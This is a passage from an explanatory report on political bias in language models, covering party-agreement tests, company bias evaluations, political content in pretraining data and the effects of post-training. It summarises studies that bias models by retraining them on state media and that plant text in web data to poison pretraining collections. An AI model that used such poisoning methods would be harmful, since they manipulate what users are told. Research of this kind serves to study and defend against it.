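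Exler and colleagues then imagined a parliament for each model, in which parties received seats in proportion to the model's agreement with them. They placed the five German parties at equal distances on a scale from −1 for the Left to 1 for the far-right AfD, and calculated each parliament's average position. Every model came out left of centre, while the actual parliament was 37 percent to the right. The smallest models averaged 9 percent to the left, the middle-sized ones 14 percent and the largest 22 percent. Newer versions of Llama were slightly further left than older ones of similar size.

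The test establishes the direction of the lean better than its size. These percentages look small partly because of the formula. Suppose a model agrees with the five parties, from left to right, on 80, 75, 70, 50 and 40 percent of the statements. It agrees with the Left twice as often as with the AfD, but its score is only 17 percent to the left. A parliament's score can move much further from zero because each voter backs only one party. The scale also puts the Greens in the middle, though few Germans would call them centrist.

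Danish researchers found a similar lean in more recent models. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that chatbots from several companies, tested in February and March 2026, took positions at or to the left of the Danish centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

The researchers then asked chatbots to recommend a party to fictitious voters, whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. The models too often recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some never put the Conservatives first. A simple left lean would not produce that pattern, so a chatbot's own answers don't reliably predict which party it will recommend. They also noted that models trained mostly on English sources may have little information about Danish politics.

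### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests in late 2025, and neither tried to place its model on a scale from left to right. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A GPT-5 model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

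- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's political view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several deserve a hearing;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Neutral questions produced little bias by this measure, and angry ones produced a moderate amount. But a score of 0.1 could come from favouring either side, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT leans left. The only result that distinguishes left from right is that angry liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than angry conservative ones did. That would fit a left lean, since a model may go along more readily with a user whose view it tends to favour.

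OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 percent of political responses could be biased. Even that is far below any of GPT-5.5's left-only shares in the *Post*'s test or its replication, so OpenAI's grader presumably counts only much clearer signs of bias.

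Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested chatbots with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a request, such as one for a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the depth, helpfulness and evidence of the two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Llama 4 scored 66.

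Anthropic also counted refusals, and Llama 4 had the highest rate, at 9 percent. Meta had said that Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of requests on debated topics. The two companies used different prompts, and both had an interest in the outcome.

The comparison with other models may favour Claude. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also used its own model as the grader. When it had GPT-5 grade a sample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people doing a similar task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that had not done what the user asked.

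Two models that agree could both be making the same mistake. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, an error that could make an automated test exaggerate a left lean. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat its test with different graders. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, the version that the *Post* tested, included sections on even-handedness and election integrity.

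A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request can score high for even-handedness and still favour the left when someone asks an open question. In the same year that Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's even-handedness test, Hall's participants saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. Rankings change again when models are tested on resisting pressure. A benchmark of this kind from Vetto, an AI evaluation vendor, placed Grok 4.3 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last.

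### Slant, one-sidedness and accuracy

An answer can look slanted, leave out one side's arguments or get facts wrong, and any of these can happen without the others. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty was one-sided and looked slanted, but it contained little that a fact-checker could mark as false. A correct summary of climate science may look slanted to someone who rejects the science. An answer can also be balanced but absurd. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's posting of memes had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

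The *Post*'s labels don't always separate one-sidedness from accuracy. The LessWrong article gives the example of tariffs. There is plenty of evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, but a chatbot that reports this evidence today may be labeled left-leaning. The Decoder makes a similar point about questions where a right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

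This defence, like Markey's argument about facts, works only where evidence can settle the question. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose contentious questions with no clear right answer, and people in both parties still saw a left slant. So accuracy can't explain all of the lean, though it may explain some of it on subjects such as climate change.

To find out how much chatbots lean, researchers would need to check the same answers for errors, list the arguments they give on each side, and have a panel from both parties rate their slant. So far, Just Facts has counted errors, the *Post* has coded arguments, and Westwood and his co-authors have collected ratings, but each group used different answers. If accurate answers that include both sides still look left-leaning to both parties, the slant must come from emphasis, wording or the final verdict.

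Some tests already look for this kind of slant. In early 2025, a commentator wrote in City Journal that his studies had found models more likely to use terms that Democratic lawmakers favour, and to describe left-leaning public figures more warmly than right-leaning ones. Hall and his co-authors plan to collect ratings on questions where the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that people may see bias even in the tone of a purely factual answer.

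## Does political content in pre-training data shape what models say?

Filingeri, Musk and Meta all blame the text that models learn from. Few developers publish that text, so Ceron and colleagues worked with Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose makers do. They chose these three because the makers had used different collections of documents. A lean in only one collection might come from its compilers' choices, while a lean in all three would suggest that English writing online leans that way. The collections do overlap, because all three include pages from Common Crawl.

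### Counting political documents

Classifying trillions of words would have cost far too much, so the team drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo's main pre-training collection, and 200,000 from most of the other collections. It left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics. A program read through each collection once and kept documents until it had its quota. Each later document could then replace a randomly chosen one in the sample, with a steadily falling probability, which gave every document the same chance of selection. Removing texts that were not in English left 473,837 documents from Dolma 3.

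Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They had instructions to consider the document's vocabulary (an author who writes "death tax" probably leans right, and one who writes "estate tax" probably leans left), the positions it takes, and what it leaves out. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document received the left or right label. If they chose opposite sides, it received Gemma's label. The neutral label covers both nonpolitical documents, such as a cake recipe, and balanced political ones, such as an impartial account of a tax bill.

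| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo's example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
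| Olmo's preference pairs | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The Dolma 3 figures come from 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents, which together make up only about 6 percent of the sample. If political pages are of average length, they still account for roughly 270 billion tokens of Olmo's web text.

These counts support part of Filingeri's complaint. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, including those that consist mostly of ordinary web pages. But 36 percent of the political documents in Dolma 3 lean right, so his claim that a model knows "no other reality" can't be right. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discuss the federal government, China and climate policy, but the left-leaning ones say more about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while the right-leaning ones say more about markets,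 taxation, gun laws and Christianity.

The counts give little support to the idea that quality filters make the text more left-leaning. Dolmino 3, which Olmo's makers filtered more strictly than Dolma 3, has the lowest ratio in the table. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, have higher ratios. This comparison is rough because the collections also differ in their sources.

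The fine-tuning material is much more lopsided than the pre-training text, but it contains less politics. Among 144,927 example conversations, the classifier found 3,289 that leaned left and 523 that leaned right.

### How reliable the labels are

The team tested its classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled. It found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and mostly mistook the rest for neutral. It did better on 145 political documents from Dolma, finding 89 percent of the right-leaning ones and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Because the classifier misses more left-leaning text, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Correcting the Dolma 3 counts with the error rates from those 145 documents would raise the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.2.

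The weakness of that correction is that all 145 documents were political, while about 94 percent of Dolma 3 is not. If the classifier wrongly assigned a side to 1 percent of neutral documents, it would add about 4,500 false labels to the 28,456 political ones. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1, depending on which side the false labels favoured. Such errors are probably rarer than that, because the researchers found that the neutral documents were mostly about subjects like programming, cancer research and sport, which even a poor classifier would seldom mistake for partisan argument.

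They also checked the result by looking at which news sites pages came from. Pages from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09 percent of Dolma 3, and pages from right-leaning outlets 0.20 percent. This imbalance is larger than the one among political documents overall, which fits Rozado's suspicion that journalism supplies part of the lean. However, 74 of the 94 popular American outlets on the list leaned left, so including more small conservative sites might have narrowed the gap.

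### From documents to a stance

A ratio of left to right can hide large differences between issues, so Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. They then gave each policy a stance score in each collection, (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones. In the Pile, Pythia's training data, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, for a score of 0.37. For free-market policies such as deregulation and privatisation, 1,680 documents opposed them and 611 supported them, a ratio of nearly three to one and a score of −0.47. Documents were almost evenly split on restricting immigration, with 459 in favour and 533 against, for a score of −0.07.

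Some of these scores are more reliable than others. Two people who labelled 200 documents by hand agreed closely about environmental protection but much less about cuts to public spending. GPT-5.4 mini made the most mistakes on law and order, the topic on which most of the collections also had their weakest stance.

The researchers used Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, to compare the documents' scores with the models' own stances on the same eight policies. An r of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together along an exact straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average r over seven pairs of a model and a collection was 0.88, so the policies that the documents favoured most tended to be the ones the models favoured most.

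### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each of the seven correlations is based on eight points, one per policy, so they are imprecise. For Falcon 2, r was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, r was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to Pythia's many unusable answers.

The average also depends heavily on one model. Five of the seven pairs use versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training, and two of those five use the same collection. Weighting the three model families equally would lower the average to about 0.82, which is still high, but three families are a small sample.

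A model can correlate perfectly with its documents and still hold different positions, because correlation compares the pattern across issues and ignores how strong the positions are and their overall level. If the documents score 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2 on three policies, a model that scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4 has a correlation of 1 with them, although its positions are twice as strong. A model that scores 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5 also has a correlation of 1, but it opposes the second policy while the documents support it. When people say that a chatbot leans left, they usually mean the overall level. In this study, the models and their documents mostly did agree in direction, except that Pythia slightly favoured immigration restrictions that its documents slightly opposed.

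A more serious problem is that the collections resemble one another. Across the eight policies, the stances of the four pre-training collections had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, and the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile was 0.997. Falcon 2's answers would therefore match the Pile, which its makers did not use, about as well as they match RefinedWeb. The data can't show whether each model reflects its own documents or whether all the models and documents reflect opinions common in English writing. People who write example answers for chatbots read the same newspapers and websites, so their answers could make a model match the web text even if pre-training had no effect on its opinions.

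An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), ran into the same difficulty. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each, and searched five open text collections for documents on each case. Llama 3 then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

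The answers of two versions of an older Olmo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the documents in their training collection. Both versions matched those documents significantly better than the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. This test is stricter than the one with eight policies, because it has four times as many points and each concerns a specific dispute. The correlations are also lower, so the documents account for only about a third to two fifths of the variation in the models' answers.

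But GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with three of the collections, including the one behind Olmo, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. OpenAI may well have used some of the same web pages, but the result still shows that a match with a collection isn't evidence that a developer used that collection. Meta's larger Llama 3 model had a match of 0.53 with a collection resembling its training data and 0.48 with Democrats, too close to tell apart. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match any collection the researchers compared it with, possibly because much of its political material came from text in other languages.

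Ceron and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by You and colleagues that used keywords on very specific topics to search for political content in C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. A keyword search takes little enough computing to cover a whole collection, but it misses any document that argues a point without using the keywords.

Ceron and colleagues say their correlations do not show that "altering the data would proportionally shift model behavior". Showing this requires changing a model's training text and measuring what happens, which none of these studies did.

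### Training the same model on different politics

An early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), used two models that are now very old: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. The researchers made copies of each model and gave each copy extra training on one of six collections of text, which were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and came from either news outlets or Reddit. Since the copies of each model started out identical, the extra text must have caused any systematic difference between them.

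Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on a scale from −10 to 10. Most of the other shifts were small. News text moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 on social questions and 0.90 on economic ones. The researchers worried that someone could use this method to build an extremely partisan model, so they tried training on more text and with more passes through it. The model stayed near the centre on economics and well short of the extremes on social issues.

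The extra text also affected tasks other than stating opinions. When Feng and colleagues trained the copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, those given left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on Black and gay people, while those given right-leaning text tended to do better on attacks on white people. In detecting misinformation, models given text from one side were stricter with the other side's media. A slant in training text can evidently affect how a model classifies text, which a political quiz would not reveal.

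This experiment shows that partisan text can cause a lean, but it doesn't show how much of a modern chatbot's lean comes from that source. The models were tiny by present standards, and the partisan text came after their ordinary pre-training instead of being mixed into it. The Political Compass is also a poor measure, for reasons later researchers gave.

### Chinese state media

The most thorough causal evidence concerns the Chinese government rather than American parties. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined six studies, one of which retrained a model. They started with Meta's Llama 2, in a version with 13 billion parameters, because it had seen very little Chinese text. They then continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

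- news articles that followed scripts written by the government;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
- a random selection of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of article.

The researchers trained each model on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same English fine-tuning, so that it could answer questions, and then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the retraining had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the retrained model's answer about half the time.

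After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80 percent of them. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about the same events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

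The win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was, so a rate of 80 percent could come from many tiny shifts. The answers about autocracy suggest that at least some shifts were large. The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

The experiment probably shows a larger effect than the same documents would have in ordinary pre-training. Models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and these models were trained on the state media last. To save computing power, the researchers also adjusted only a small set of numbers added to the model, instead of the whole model. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment imitates commercial training.

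Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, to find out whether commercial models could have been trained on such material. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with state-scripted or state-approved news, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material from pages that had copied it.

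The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases almost exactly, which suggests they had seen them in training.

### Audits of commercial chatbots

If Chinese state media influences commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because a model relies more on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each was originally in. The judges, nine research assistants, chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. When the questions were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

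With another model as the judge, the figures were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o, 68.8 for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the bigger gap. The pattern also held for questions from real users. The team reports on its website that it replicated the audit with newer models.

A difference between languages could have other causes. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to their government than English-speaking writers are, even without copying state newspapers. The retraining experiment gives this some support, because random Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. Developers may also do more of their later training in English. To separate state control from national sentiment, the researchers compared 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers. Where the press is less free,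 models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it is freest, they were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the local one. National pride alone would not obviously produce that pattern, but countries with a free press also differ from the others in many other ways.

In a further comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the prompts, whether in Chinese or in English. DeepSeek may have trained its model on different documents, but it also has to follow Chinese rules for AI developers, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

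### Why the effect may be smaller in American politics

The Chinese results show that one-sided text can change a fairly large model's answers on political subjects, but not that a ratio of 1.77 to 1 in English text would do the same. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. American progressives produce a lot of text, but they don't work from a central script, and they write in the most common language in most training collections. Their arguments appear there alongside billions of words from people who disagree. Llama 2's training data contained almost no Chinese, so 6,400 articles could supply much of what it learned about Chinese politics in that language.

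Small languages are vulnerable for the same reason. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media of all kinds, from the BBC to Russia's RT, supplied 0.19 to 0.6 percent of the pages in English web collections between 2013 and 2025. It supplied 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian.

They also found that the mix of training text can change without any decision by an AI company. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The steep rise at the end of that period came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but using the 2022 classifications gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. If American newspapers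 block those programs more often than partisan websites do, the political balance of English training text could shift in the same way, although Li and colleagues did not study that.

Someone could also deliberately try to change the mix of training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders could get text they planted on other people's web pages into about 0.13 percent of the documents in a training collection, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. They simulated this without planting text on real sites.

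To measure the effect, they trained small models from scratch with controlled amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up a thousandth of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, went from preferring the favoured company 52.5 percent of the time to 71.5 percent. A hundredth of that amount raised the figure to 63.7 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The largest model kept about 14 percent of the shift from the larger amount, while the smallest kept about 40 percent.

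This seems to conflict with the Chinese experiment, in which the slant was still strong after fine-tuning. Differences between the two experiments could explain it. Llama 2 was trained on the state media at the end of its pre-training and then fine-tuned in English, which may have had little effect on its Chinese answers. The models in Graf and colleagues were trained on the planted text throughout pre-training and were fine-tuned in the same language. If their result carries over to politics in English, a lean from the web text could fade before users see it, unless the later training material leans the same way, as it does for Olmo.

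### Would balancing the documents help?

Balancing the political documents in Dolma 3 looks easy on paper. A developer could remove 7,936 left-leaning documents, less than 2 percent of the sample, to leave equal numbers on each side. Or the developer could keep everything and repeat the right-leaning documents about 1.77 times on average. That much repetition wouldn't be unusual, since Olmo's makers already repeated their best-scoring pages up to seven times.

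Finding the documents is harder. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one specialised chip to label 100,000 documents. At that speed, labelling the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo's makers removed duplicates would take 97,000 days of chip time, or about three months on 1,024 chips. That is twice as long as the whole base-model training of the largest Olmo 3. A developer could avoid most of this work by labelling only pages that a simpler program had already sorted under politics, but would then miss slanted pages on other topics. Using small classifiers on all the documents would also take less computing, but the ones the team tried were much less accurate.

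Equal totals of left- and right-leaning documents would not balance each issue either. The Pile is almost balanced on immigration but very unbalanced on free markets, so repeating all its right-leaning documents equally often could overcorrect the first and undercorrect the second. A developer would have to balance the collection issue by issue, deciding which issues count and what balance is fair on each. Someone who thinks most economists are right about tariffs would not want as many documents for tariffs as against them.

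It is uncertain how much balancing the political text in pre-training data would change a large model. If a base model reproduced the frequencies in its political text, balancing Dolma 3 would lower the left's share of the model's arguments from 64 to 50 percent, a noticeable but not enormous change. Feng and colleagues found small shifts with news text, which suggests that the effect on stated opinions could be even smaller. The Chinese experiment points to larger effects, though under conditions that favoured them. Balancing the pre-training text also wouldn't change the fine-tuning examples, which include more than six left-leaning conversations for each right-leaning one.

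Training a large model twice, once on ordinary text and once on politically balanced text, would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so. Ceron and colleagues leave changes to the training data for future work, and Waight and colleagues say that training many models from scratch on different mixtures costs too much. Companies may have tried something similar, but Meta didn't say in its Llama 4 announcement whether it balanced political documents.

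A small version of this experiment would need little computing. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four servers, and other researchers could use the same design with arguments about taxes in place of praise for Boeing. But small base models are bad at answering political questions. Even Olmo's base model, with 7 billion parameters, showed only weak stances, and Pythia, with 12 billion, often gave no usable answer. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that a model assigns to left-wing and right-wing statements, as Graf and colleagues did with companies, but they would have to show that those probabilities predict what a finished chatbot tells its users. To study a model closer to the ones people use, a team could retrain Olmo with its published data and code, changing only the political documents. With the largest version, each run would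 repeat the 47 days of base-model training.

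## Does later training create or strengthen the lean?

Testing the effect of later training costs much less than retraining a model on different documents. Many developers publish both a base model and the assistant they built from it, so researchers can put the same questions to both. If the answers differ, the later training is the likely cause, provided both models can answer the questions properly.

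Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies (Mistral, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). The questions were about disputes between countries, not taxes or abortion. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers replaced A and B with 28 pairs of countries and asked the models, in English, French and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably.

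They also swapped the roles and asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should change its answer when the question changes. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced that change reliably, and the main results use just those 31.

Each result is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing one country divided by the probability of choosing the other. Zero means no preference, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In English, Qwen's base model scored −0.15 for China, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, close enough to even to be chance. The finished chatbot scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

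This preference persisted when the researchers told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, though its odds on the main question fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. It also didn't depend on facts about real countries. Among eight invented ones, Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong" and least favoured "Bretherland". The preference weakened a lot when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing. The odds fell to about 2.3 to 1, and across 60 answers Qwen picked China barely more often than the other country.

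The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China and every Chinese model except Yi moved towards it, so six of seven moved towards their developer's side. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. That is a p-value of 0.125, and researchers usually want one below 0.05. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 0.032. However, GLM's base model behaved so oddly that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some later training. Without GLM, five of six models match, and the simpler test's p-value rises to about 0.22. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

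### Countries and policies

Bladon and Bent conclude that models' preferences between countries originate in post-training, but Olmo 3's policy preferences seem to start earlier. Ceron and colleagues found that its base model already leaned the same way as its finished versions on all eight policies they tested, though more weakly, and the base model's stance on two of them was not statistically clear.

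Both findings could be right, because they concern different subjects. Web pages about childcare or carbon taxes often argue for a policy, so a base model can learn which position is more common. Few pages discuss whether Indonesia or Canada was right to shoot down an aircraft, and writers' sympathies depend on the countries involved. Chinese developers also have to follow government rules about what their chatbots say, which pushes their post-training in a national direction. Nothing closely comparable affects how an American company handles the minimum wage.

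Training on documents can also create preferences between countries. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government by continuing its pre-training on Chinese news. So the phrase "Not the Data" in Bladon and Bent's title is too strong, even if post-training had the larger effect in the models they tested. It also implies a false choice between data and post-training, which itself uses data.

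### Can a base model take a political test?

Base models continue text, so a questionnaire may not show what they have absorbed. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that an older Olmo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. It still answered "no" to 1,156 of them after instruction tuning, so its answers don't indicate its politics.

The same problem affected *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, the study that did most to popularise the idea of neutral base models. Rozado gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families as well as to the 24 chatbots. The base models scored near the political centre, but Rozado could hardly distinguish their results from random answers. On average, 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent of the chatbots'. He used GPT-3.5 to sort responses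 into the tests' answer categories, and for the base models its sorting matched his own only 56 percent of the time.

Rozado thought the base models scored near the centre because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out, not because the answers were moderate, and he called these results inconclusive. He said pre-training might supply a lean that becomes visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. In *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Mowshowitz (2024) told a much larger audience that most base models land near the centre, but left out Rozado's warning. The Western Journal's explanation of liberal chatbots relied on the same claim.

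Bladon and Bent's test worked better. For six of the seven base models, the two permitted answers together received nearly all the next-token probability. For Mistral's base model, they received only 0.0004, so its score means little. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model could have a preference that their questions fail to bring out, and that post-training may only have made it measurable.

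### Amplifying what was already there

Post-training makes models more decisive, which can make a faint lean obvious. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found that the base version of a large Llama model gave "yes" an average probability of 55 percent, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so it was close to undecided on most questions. In the finished version, the average was 50 percent and the standard deviation was 41 points, because the model had become more confident in both its "yes" and "no" answers.

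Suppose a base model gives the left-leaning answer a probability of 55 percent, and post-training multiplies that answer's log-odds by ten. The log-odds rise from 0.2 to 2, and the probability rises to 88 percent. On a questionnaire, the model would show a clear lean where it had shown almost none before, although nobody had added political content.

Olmo 3 fits this explanation, since its finished versions lean the same way as its base model but more strongly. Its fine-tuning examples could also explain the stronger lean, because they lean the same way and take a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training text on five of the eight policies. Similarly, the base versions of the Western models in Bladon and Bent's study were all slightly against China, and the finished versions were more so.

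Amplification can't explain Qwen's preference for China. The base model's score was negative, and multiplying it by ten would only make it more negative. Even at the top of its margin of error, the base model scored only about 0.04, so its log-odds would have to be multiplied by more than 70 to reach 2.91. Alibaba's post-training probably added the preference, whether or not anyone there intended it, unless the test missed a strong preference in the base model.

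An early comparison suggests that post-training can both create and strengthen a political lean. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 Pew Research survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave each answer with the share of Americans in various groups who had chosen it.

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always chooses the last scores 0.

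| Americans who are | OpenAI's davinci (base) | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (finished) | AI21's j1-grande (base) | AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta (finished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The base models were closest to moderates. OpenAI's finished model was less like every group than its base version, but it moved closer to liberals in relative terms because its similarity fell by 0.111 with very conservative Americans and by only 0.057 with very liberal ones. AI21's finished model shifted very slightly in the same direction. Training a model on human feedback therefore does not always move it strongly to the left.

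OpenAI's model had become less similar to everyone partly because it typically gave one answer a probability above 99 percent, while real Democrats and Republicans disagree among themselves. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues describe its answers as approaching caricatures of liberal opinion. They also noticed that the groups it matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, many of whom were young and college-educated. They did not conclude that the raters had caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial products.

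Post-training can also make a model take sides less often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and found more neutral answers after instruction tuning in all three model families it compared. The share rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. A chatbot can therefore take sides less often than its base model and still lean further when it gives an opinion.

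### Which stage changes the answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves and tested them along the way, since comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which part of post-training made the difference. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and fine-tuned each on one of two popular sets of example conversations. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

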